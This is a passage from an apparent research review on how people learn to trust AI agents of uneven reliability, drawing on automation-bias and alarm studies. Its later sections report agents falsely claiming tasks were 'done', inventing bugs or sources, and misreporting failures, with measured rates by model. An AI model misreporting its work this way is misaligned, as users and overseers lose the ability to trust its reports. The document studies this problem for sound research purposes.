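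The formula also treats every error as final, whereas an agent can often detect a mistake and repair it. With 20 independent steps at 95 percent, repairs change the result as follows:

| Share of step errors the agent repairs | Task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |

An agent that repairs most of its errors can succeed more often on a long task than one that makes fewer errors but repairs none. How many it can repair depends on whether the errors are visible. A tool that times out returns an error message, and the agent can try again. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled such failures with little loss of accuracy. When an agent misreads a requirement, it gets no error message, so later steps may build on the mistake.

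### The user's own mix of tasks

The invented agent would have a different overall reliability for another team. It would succeed 87.5 percent of the time if 10 of the team's 100 tasks concerned the billing system, and 50 percent of the time if 60 did. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, builds an argument on this point using the operational profile, a standard idea from software engineering. A program's operational profile lists the demands a user makes on it and how often each occurs. The probability of failure for that user is the sum of the relative frequencies of the demands that make the program fail. Two people who run the same program can therefore have different probabilities of failure.

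Zhao illustrates this with two sets of reading-comprehension questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of one set correctly and 55.2 percent of the other. If 80 percent of a user's questions were like the easier set and the rest like the harder one, GPT-4o's reliability for that user would be 84 percent. If only 20 percent were like the easier set, it would be 62 percent, which is on the other side of the crossover. These mixtures are hypothetical, and GPT-4o is an older model that was answering questions, not working as an agent.

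Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. In Zhao's running example, a customer-support system that handles billing disputes, handing the conversation to a person could count as a success or a failure. Reliability also depends on wording. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes that preserved meaning altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A user who usually phrases requests in a way the model handles badly has a less reliable system than a colleague with the same tasks.

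Zhao argues that benchmark scores do not establish reliability in use, because benchmarks tend to collect difficult tasks that expose weaknesses. Zhao compares them to tests that look for faults in ordinary software, where the number of faults can mislead because some cause failures far more often than others. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every 5 years would prevent ten times as many.

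Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about borrowing from classical reliability engineering. The classical definition of reliability requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that agents currently have none of these. They offer measures that researchers can compute in the meantime. Zhao thinks the classical concept still applies and only the modelling is harder. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since Zhao's paper is a research agenda and nobody has yet shown that the whole method works. Learning a user's operational profile is hard when records are incomplete, privacy limits what a company can collect, and the user's work changes.

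### What could replace "percent correct"

In the older experiments, an aid's percent correct showed whether it was above or below the crossover and helped determine how much people should believe each output. No single measure of an agent's reliability serves both purposes.

| Measure | What it could replace | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one kind of task | The error rate that an experimenter set | Which attempts fail, and differences within the kind |
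| Success rate weighted by the user's mix of tasks | The overall reliability compared with the crossover | Where the failures fall |
| Share of tasks solved on every run | Nothing in the older studies | Tasks that the agent solves most of the time |
| 80 percent time horizon | A rough reliability level for tasks of a given length | Every difference between tasks except length |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | The aid's sensitivity, *d′* | How often the agent succeeds at all |

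The weighted success rate corresponds most naturally to the figure that Wickens and Dixon related to performance. Like Conflict Probe's reliability, it depends on which cases one counts, so it would rise if one included many easy tasks that the user would never have given the agent.

For decisions about individual outputs, success rates by kind of task are more useful. Discrimination could improve on them if users saw the agent's confidence. It is directly comparable to an alarm's sensitivity. Under the signal-detection assumptions used earlier, an alarm that is right 75 percent of the time has a discrimination of 0.83. Neither success rates nor discrimination gives the probability that a report of success is true, which also depends on how often an agent claims success after failing.

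Measuring any of these rates takes many attempts. An agent that completes 19 of 20 tasks of one kind has an observed success rate of 95 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 75 to 99.9 percent. Zhao's example of an acceptance rule requires 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.5 percent of billing conversations end in a serious failure. Even with no serious failures, meeting this rule would take 119 independent conversations, and the count would have to start again after a substantial change to the model, its instructions or the customers' requests.

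## Can people learn where an uneven system is reliable?

Researchers can estimate an agent's success rate by running it many times, but its users have only their own experience. The older findings depend on the assumption that people can learn an aid's error rate from experience alone. To use an uneven system well, people also need a mental model of it, which *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as an understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. Experiments show that people learn even a single error rate slowly and incompletely, and often judge one part of a system by the failures of another.

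### Learning a single error rate

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, had students classify ships with the help of an automated aid, and Hutchinson and colleagues used the same task in a related 2023 study. The aid's reliability changed during most of these experiments, and nobody warned the students.

| Experiment | Ships | Aid's reliability |
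|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships, then 75% for both groups |
| 2022 study, first experiment | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 ships |
| 2022 study, second experiment | 160 | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024), students assigned each ship to one of six types, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Few users of real automation learn the right answer after every decision.

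In the 2023 study, students underestimated the aid's reliability at first. When it changed to 75 percent, both groups' estimates moved towards that figure but never reached it. In the 2022 study, students who had experienced a period of low reliability gave lower estimates later, when the aid was highly reliable again. Estimates also dropped immediately after an error.

The underestimation may come partly from the slider, which started at 50 percent before each estimate and could have drawn students' answers towards the middle. But that would not explain the lasting effect of a bad spell, because the slider started at the same point for everyone.

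Strickland and colleagues re-analysed the estimates of 240 students to find out how they learned. A model that gives equal weight to every past experience fitted poorly. The model that fitted best overall assumes that a person keeps two running estimates and updates both after each ship:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The slow estimate has a small learning rate α and the fast one a large α. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. For the students in the 2023 study whose aid started at 90 percent, the average values were about 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. If both estimates start at 0.90, these values give the following sequence:

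| After | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One error | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| A second error | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| A correct answer | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Two errors in a row sharply lower the reported estimate, and one correct answer nearly restores it. The slow estimate takes about 23 ships to move halfway to a new true rate (0.97²³ is about 0.5). A person who learns this way overreacts to short runs of errors and adapts slowly to real changes.

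Not everyone learned this way. One group's aid dropped only from 90 to 70 percent and then recovered. Of the students in that group whose data clearly favoured one model, 47 percent were best described by a model with no learning. Some of them may not have been trying, and a 20-point drop that lasts 40 ships is easy to overlook.

Students sensibly accepted the aid's advice more often when they thought it more reliable than their own judgement. But after a period of low reliability, their acceptance no longer matched their estimates of the aid's reliability, so people who estimate reliability more accurately may not always use an aid better.

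The aid's errors in these experiments were unrelated to the kind of ship, so students had no weak area to discover. Strickland and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Bansal and colleagues (2019), whose aid failed under particular combinations of task features. How well people performed with that aid depended on how complicated the rule behind the errors was and whether the aid failed every time the rule applied or only sometimes. If an agent usually fails at one kind of work for reasons its user cannot see, its errors are likely to be hard to learn in both respects.

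### What a changing error rate does to attention

Variation in reliability can also help by keeping people alert. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

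After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing what it had missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. This was true even when the constant reliability was low, so the problem was not simply justified confidence in a good device. The difference disappeared when monitoring was people's only task. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

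Variation in an agent's reliability is less likely to have this benefit. In the flight simulation, participants were already supposed to watch for every kind of malfunction that the routine missed, and each period of poor performance lasted ten minutes. An agent can switch between a task it does well and one it does badly within a single request, and the user may not know that the two tasks differ.

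People can benefit less from an aid when its good and bad advice is mixed in random order. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* studies an aid that helps people classify shapes. The aid made people more efficient at difficult tasks when reliable, unreliable and unaided trials came in separate blocks, but the gain was less apparent when the trials came in random order.

### One bad aid among several

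The user of a system with several parts can judge each part separately (component-specific trust) or judge the system as a whole (system-wide trust). Early evidence suggested that people judge the parts separately. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Participants lost trust in that subsystem but not in the others.

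Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants steered a simulated uncrewed aircraft while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one overall judgment. The study was small, and one bad aid made up half of the system.

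Later studies used more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were right 70 or 100 percent of the time. Participants performed better when they were told about the aids and given feedback, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested that their trust was largely system-wide. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), only one of eight gauges was ever unreliable. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that distrust still spread to the other seven, and that false alarms spread it more than misses did.

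In two surveys, Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 people to imagine renting a car. People who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, or that the low-fuel light was faulty, gave lower trust ratings to unrelated devices, such as the landing gear or the brakes, than people who read a version without the fault. Those who said they felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust. Surveys about imagined faults are weaker evidence than behaviour, though. The loss of trust may also be partly reasonable, since oxygen masks that drop by mistake could be a sign of poor maintenance elsewhere on the aircraft.

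Whether system-wide trust is a mistake therefore depends on whether failures share a cause. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong, succeeding 90 percent of the time on every task, or weak, succeeding 50 percent of the time on every task. The user expects it to succeed 70 percent of the time. If it fails at its first task, the probability that it is strong falls from 50 to 17 percent by Bayes' theorem, and its expected success rate on any other task falls to 57 percent. If the agent's abilities at different tasks are unrelated, the same failure should not change the user's expectations for other tasks. In the gauge experiments, the good aids stayed reliable regardless of the bad one's errors, so distrusting them was a mistake.

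A single agent that does many kinds of work falls somewhere between these cases, because one model does all of it, but not equally well. A user who forms one overall opinion of the uneven agent in the previous section would put its reliability at 72.5 percent, which is too low for the bug fixes and far too high for the billing changes. Research on system-wide trust has concentrated on users losing trust in the good parts of a system. For an agent's user, trusting the weak parts too much may do more harm.

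The closest experiment to this situation is in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022). In a simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by giving the job to a voice assistant. Half of them had one assistant for all four rooms, while the rest had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. After 12 trials without errors, the living-room lights began to fail 40 percent of the time, while the other rooms continued to work perfectly.

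| | One voice: before → after | Four voices: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in living-room lights (0–100) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms, average | 46 → 65 | 45 → 42 |
| Share of trials using the assistant, living room | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Share of trials using the assistant, other rooms | 34% → 51% | 36% → 35% |

Students who heard four voices lost trust only in the faulty room, while those who heard one voice also gained trust in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues count this gain as system-wide trust because the faulty room influenced ratings of the working ones. It can also be read as a sign that students judged each room separately, since the one-voice group ended up trusting the working rooms three times as much as the faulty one. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often students used the assistants, although the one-voice group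 appeared to turn to the working rooms more on average.

People can therefore learn where one assistant is weak, at least under good conditions. The students had no other task and no time pressure, the four jobs had obvious labels, and the assistant announced each failure. Participants tended to be busier in studies that found system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues also note that only three studies in this literature ran over several days, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. Longer experience may teach people to judge each part separately, but nobody has tested this directly.

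### Guessing from one answer to another kind of task

Users of a language model have to decide for themselves which tasks are alike, because the model has no gauges or rooms to separate them. They then have to guess from one result how it will do on a similar task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

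For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their beliefs, which is often sensible when the subjects are unrelated. When people did change their beliefs, the changes were consistent enough for a program to predict from the text of the two questions.

A model that breaks these expectations can do worse in use than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may give it all three kinds of question, and if they are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

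Using their data, Vafa and colleagues estimated how models would perform on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes did little harm, larger models did better. When mistakes did more harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident about them after brief contact. These models are now old, and the survey concerned unnamed models answering exam-style questions. The mechanism does not depend on the particular model, but the size of the effect today is unknown.

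Field evidence fits this account. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. The paper argues that a model's errors are often local and hard to predict, so its value depends on whether the user can find where it is reliable, as well as on its average quality.

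*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when a model fails at something easy. The participants, 577 American adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The rules made it best to bid what they thought the tool was worth.

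Participants who saw one error in the demonstrations bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 for those who saw three and $0.21 for those who saw five. If those error rates had carried over to the new diagrams, the tool would have been worth $0.45 per attempt to the first group and $0.25 to the last. That is a 20-cent difference, but their bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions, which could also fail, so the low bids after one error may have been reasonable. The weak response to the error rate is harder to justify, and it resembles the slow learning in the ship experiments.

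Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. They found no significant difference in bids ($0.23 against $0.25), although failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. They suggest that limits unlike human ones may be acceptable if people can see them clearly. A calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for conversation, but people understand its limits. Because the main comparison used average bids, it cannot show whether people learned to avoid the tool for the particular diagrams it got wrong.

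People who are taught where a model succeeds and fails can apply the lesson too widely. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), users learned descriptions of the questions a model tends to get right or wrong. Before the teaching, they expected the model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios. Afterwards they expected it to fail on only 3, possibly because they mistakenly applied a lesson about other questions that the model answers well.

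### Why agents are harder to learn

The first obstacle is that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can use a model's internal activity, before it starts to answer, to predict whether it will solve a mathematics or programming problem. The difficulty these classifiers detect differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty. Subject matter may be no better a guide, so knowing that a model is good at medicine may not help people predict which medical tasks it will do well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds that a model's accuracy varies widely between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject does not explain the variation.

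This also makes it less useful to test a system on easy cases, a common way of getting to know it. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some users tested an AI partner on moves where the right choice seemed obvious, and used the result to decide when to let it lead. Success on such moves is weak evidence of success on harder ones if the partner's difficulties lie elsewhere. Models' predictions about their own success may help, since most models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) predicted better than chance which programming tasks they would solve.

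The second obstacle is missing feedback. In the ship experiments, students found out the right answer every time. An agent can describe failed work as fluently as successful work, so its user often learns of a failure only by checking, or weeks later when something breaks. Suppose an agent succeeds at a share *p* of tasks, and its user discovers a share *q* of the failures and counts the rest as successes. Even a user with a perfect memory will then estimate the agent's reliability as *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

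An agent might be right 80 percent of the time both at writing programs and at summarising research. If the user discovers 90 percent of the faulty programs but only 20 percent of the faulty summaries, the agent will appear 82 percent reliable at programs and 96 percent reliable at summaries. The user would trust it more with summaries, where its errors are harder to see, and more experience would not correct this.

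The third difficulty is that developers release new models every few months, and a new version may improve at one kind of task and not at another. Suppose someone gives an agent ten tasks a week, two each of five kinds, learns the result of every one, and updates as slowly as the students in the 2023 ship study. They would need 23 results for each kind of task to move their estimate halfway to a new success rate, which would take more than 11 weeks. By then the model may have changed again.

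The 2022 ship experiments suggest that the harm could last longer still, because a spell of poor performance kept estimates lower after the aid recovered. Someone who gave up on an early agent for a certain kind of work may be slow to notice that its successor can do it. But those experiments lasted only 160 ships, and participants did not know that the aid had changed. Announcing a new version could prompt users to judge it afresh, or lead them to expect improvement on every task.

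## Is a confident fabrication a miss, a false alarm or neither?

A confident fabrication can be a miss, a false alarm or neither, depending on what it leads the user to do. Suppose a developer acts on everything in an agent's report about a program.

| False statement in the report | What the developer does | Closest older category |
|---|---|---|
| "All the tests pass" | Accepts faulty work | Miss |
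| "The login code has a bug" | Changes code that worked | False alarm |
| "The crashes come from a full disk", when they have another cause | Repairs the wrong thing | Wrong advice |
| An invented source for a correct answer | Acts correctly but passes on the invented source | None, because a signal table would count a hit |

The classification matters because, in Meyer's theory, misses reduce reliance and false alarms reduce compliance. Separate research found that people often follow wrong advice even when they could easily find evidence against it.

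### The agent as an alarm on its own work

An agent's closing message can be compared to an alarm that detects only task failure. A warning, an admission of failure or a question is an alert, since each gives the user a reason to step in. "Done" is the all-clear. A false report of success is then a miss, and a needless question is a false alarm.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 70. It reports "done" on 68 of the successes and on 24 of the 30 failures. A later version succeeds at 90 and reports "done" on 88 of the successes and on 8 of the 10 failures.

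| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a warning or question (hits) | 6 | 2 |
| Failures reported as "done" (misses) | 24 | 8 |
| Successes with a warning or question (false alarms) | 2 | 2 |
| Successes reported as "done" (correct all-clears) | 68 | 88 |
| Share of failures flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Share of "done" reports that are right | 74% | 92% |
| Share of warnings and questions that are justified | 75% | 50% |

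The later version is no better at detecting its own failures, but its "done" is much more likely to be right because it fails less often. An agent that reported "done" every time would be right 70 percent of the time at the earlier success rate and 90 percent at the later one, so self-monitoring adds only about 4 points in the first case and 2 in the second. For the earlier version's "done" to be right 92 percent of the time without the agent succeeding more often, it would have to flag 24 of its 30 failures instead of 6.

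The difference affects when checking is worthwhile. If accepting a failed task wastes 100 minutes, accepting "done" unchecked wastes 26 minutes on average with the earlier version and about 8 with the later one. An 8-minute check that always reveals a failure is clearly worthwhile with the earlier version, but with the later one it takes about as much time as it saves.

The warnings become less credible as the agent improves. If people respond to an agent as they do to an alarm, users of the later version will more readily accept its reports that a task is done but pay less attention to its warnings and questions, even though it flags the same share of its failures.

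The share of failures flagged can also understate the share of its errors that an agent detects, because an agent, unlike an engine alarm, can repair faults before it reports. Suppose its first attempt leaves 40 of the 100 tasks faulty. It detects 16 of these faults, repairs 10 and flags the other 6. The user sees 30 failures with 6 flagged, or 20 percent, as with the earlier version, although the agent detected 40 percent of its errors.

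### Where the comparison with an alarm fails

An alarm's silence suggests that nothing is wrong, but users can't rely on an agent's silence in the same way, because an agent that stops without any message has probably not finished the task. Advani analysed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. The analysis excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped partway and wrote neither.

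Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the result. If a report of failure counts as an alarm, these designs have a hit rate of zero, and their "success" reports are correct exactly as often as the agents succeed. The other two designs, which ran on older models such as GPT-4o, reported 24 percent of the failures for which they wrote a status.

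The table assumes that a task either succeeds or fails, but a task can also partly succeed. Suppose that in 20 of the earlier version's 68 correct "done" reports, the main work is finished but a small part of the request is missing. A lenient user would count 74 percent of the "done" reports as correct (68 of 92), and a strict user 52 percent (48 of 92). A closing message can also be both an alert and an all-clear, such as "I have cancelled the booking but could not confirm the refund". When Advani sorted 1,730 failures in customer-service tasks by the wording of the agent's last message, 21 percent fitted neither "false success" nor "honest failure", because the message contained both kinds of wording or neither.

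An experimenter who knows the state of the engine knows whether an alarm was false. When an agent stops to ask a question, nobody can observe whether the question was needless, because that depends on whether the agent would have succeeded without the answer. Researchers could estimate this by running the same task again and telling the agent to continue without asking, but a user cannot.

### Each claim as an alert

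An alternative is to treat every statement in the agent's output as a separate signal. A report of a bug that does not exist is then a false alarm, and a developer who changes the code in response is complying with it. This closely matches older research when the agent's job is to find problems. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultations, cites a study of programs that interpret electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the program's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

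The cry-wolf effect should apply here. Someone who looks into several invented bugs will probably respond more slowly to the next report, and may ignore it when busy. The rarity of real bugs should matter too, since an agent searching a nearly faultless program will have few to report among the invented ones.

But an electrocardiogram program gives a verdict on a fixed question. An agent that reviews a program can report any of an unlimited number of possible bugs, so nobody can count the bugs it correctly did not report. Without that count, nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate, its sensitivity (*d′*, how well it tells signal from noise) or its overall reliability. The share of its bug reports that are right (the positive predictive value) can still be calculated, and compliance should depend on that share, so the prediction about compliance still applies.

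A researcher can restore the missing count by giving the agent a fixed list, such as 240 files to mark as sound or faulty. An unflagged file can then be taken again as one the agent judged sound, but only if the agent examined every file. When an agent reviews a whole program and lists three bugs, a reader may assume there are no others, but the agent may have looked at only a few files.

Fabrications also differ from false alarms because they often include what looks like evidence. An alarm signals only that a condition is present, while an invented bug report may name a file and a line, quote code and explain how the error arises. In the alarm experiments, people checked the device against something independent of it, such as a gauge or a heat image. With an agent, the test results a user checks may come from the same report, and the agent may have invented them too. Even genuine results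 are misleading if the agent's tests were too weak to reveal the fault.

### Wrong advice

An aid can correctly detect a problem and still be wrong about what to do. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid announced faults, named their causes and recommended repairs. At the last of 14 faults, it raised the alarm correctly but named the wrong cause. This would count as a hit in a signal detection table, but 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair.

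In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier classified such cases by the user's error instead of the machine's. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, defines the two types:

- An **omission error** happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it.
- A **commission error** happens when a person follows an aid's directive or warning without verifying it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

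Mosier and Skitka called the tendency behind omission and commission errors automation bias. Commission errors include following false alarms and wrong advice, so they cover cases that the signal table cannot.

Skitka's first experiment measured both. Eighty students kept a circle on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Students knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The figures below are average numbers of correct responses, and the one marked with an asterisk is calculated from the published totals.

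| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0* |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it overlooked 3 percent. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but the reported mean implies 59 percent.) The aided students followed 65 percent of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Excessive faith in the aid probably doesn't fully explain these errors, because the students estimated on average that about 82 percent of its directives were correct, and the true figure was 94 percent.

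Skitka published the study with Mosier and Mark Burdick, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it as a warning about cockpit automation. However, the aided students did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses from the aid and losing about 6. Someone who judged the aid only by its failures would conclude that students were better off without it.

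#### Do people fail to look, or do they ignore what they see?

Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices and were told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, and most students chose whichever source was more reliable. A similar study about a car found an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people don't look at the other evidence.

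The life-support experiment mostly supports this. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, and those who accepted it had looked at 49 percent. But a fifth of those who accepted it, only three or four students, had looked at every reading needed to show that it was wrong. This is weak evidence that opening the right files may not be enough to catch a fabrication. The scenario studies could not reveal this problem, because students in them were told what the gauges meant.

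#### Wrong advice compared with missing advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, directly compared missing advice with incorrect advice. Earlier studies of decision aids had not separated the type of error from how much people expected it. Participants managed a simulated environmental control system, some of them with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning. When it failed, one group got no advice ("automation gone") and another got incorrect advice ("automation wrong"). A control group worked without an aid.

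While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and had less work to do. Both failures reversed these gains. Incorrect advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did, while missing advice made people take longer. Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of incorrect advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency, meaning that people had stopped monitoring closely enough.

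A confident fabrication resembles the aid's incorrect advice, whereas a crash or an admitted failure resembles its missing advice, because the user can see that something is absent. The experiment therefore suggests that a fabrication will do more harm than a crash at the same point in a task, at least the first time. It does not show how long the difference lasts. In the life-support experiment, 80 percent of the students who had only heard that the aid could fail overlooked the first fault it missed, but 22 percent overlooked the second.

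#### What changes when the advice comes from an agent

*Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, by Wickens, describes complacency as no longer monitoring the process, and automation bias as doing what the automation recommends without looking at the data behind it. These can be separate failures in a control room, where the aid is sometimes silent and sometimes gives advice. Someone who accepts an agent's false "done" without verifying it makes both errors in one act, missing a fault the agent did not detect (an omission error) by following its explicit statement (a commission error).

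Wrong advice is also harder to correct than a wrong yes-or-no answer. Someone who learns that an alarm is false knows that nothing is wrong, but someone who learns that the agent named the wrong cause of a crash still has to find the right one, and there may be hundreds of possibilities. The user therefore needs skill both to reject the bad answer and to replace it.

Some advice is partly right and partly wrong. *Black Box Warning* predicts that language models supporting clinical decisions will make errors of both omission and commission, and gives the example of starting antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection. The patient does need the drugs, so the recommendation is not a false alarm, but its timing is wrong.

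### Predictions that could carry over

Four predictions depend only on quantities that can be defined for an agent. Researchers could test each one by giving participants work from a simulated agent and later telling them whether it succeeded.

| Prediction | How to test it |
|---|---|
| People accept "done" according to how often it is right, not only how often the agent succeeds | Compare two agents that both succeed at 70 of 100 tasks, where one flags 6 of its 30 failures and the other flags 24 |
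| Invented bugs make people slower to act on later bug reports | Vary the share of reports that are invented while keeping the number of real bugs the same |
| A false success does more harm than a crash at the first failure | Give two groups the same unfinished work, with a "done" for one and an error message for the other |
| Experience of one kind of error makes people check for that kind only | Expose one group to false "done" reports and another to wrong diagnoses, then measure how often each checks both |

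The first comparison could mislead if people respond to the warnings themselves. An agent that flags 24 failures interrupts its user much more often than one that flags 6, and people may judge it worse even though its "done" reports are more credible.

The fourth prediction comes from the life-support experiments. Students who had met two missed faults in training looked at the system more often than other students while the aid was silent (19 times a minute compared with 14), and only 18 percent overlooked the first fault the aid missed in the test. But they checked its diagnoses no more than the other students did, and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not seem to monitor more while the aid was silent.

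This separation may not carry over to agents. The life-support aid displayed its alarms and diagnoses as separate functions, while an agent delivers "done", a diagnosis and a list of changes in a single message. If people judge the message as a whole, one false "done" could also lower their trust in the diagnoses. If they judge each part separately, a user who has learned to test every "done" may still accept an invented explanation of why the program failed.

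## How often do agents report success that did not happen?

In published tests, the rate of false success reports ranges from less than 1 percent to 94 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in how often the agents completed the tasks. Some of it comes from differences in counting, because researchers may divide the number of false successes by all attempts, by failed attempts or by reports of success. Someone reading "done" needs the last rate, because subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that a success report is true (its predictive value).

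### Three rates from the same runs

The largest comparison is Advani's analysis of 9,876 public test runs, in which agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run counted as a success if an automated check found that the company's database ended in the state the task required. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. People who read 200 of these messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5 percent of cases.

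| | Airline | Shop | Telephone company | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 | 9,876 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 | 1,730 |
| False successes as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% | 36% |
| False successes as a share of attempts | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 6% |
| False successes as a share of success reports | 11% | 12% | 0.4% | 7% |

The last row is based on the assumption that every successful run ended with a claim of success. It also leaves out the 361 failures whose wording was mixed or unclear. Counting them all as claims of success would raise the overall share from 7 to 11 percent.

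The agents misreported more than a third of their failures, but they failed at only 18 percent of attempts, so about 93 percent of their success reports were right. In the earlier example, where a check takes 8 minutes, reports are worth checking unless more than 92 percent are right. By that standard, reports from the airline's and the shop's agents would be worth checking, but those from the telephone company's agents would not.

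The share of failures that models reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These figures alone do not show which models' reports a user can trust more.

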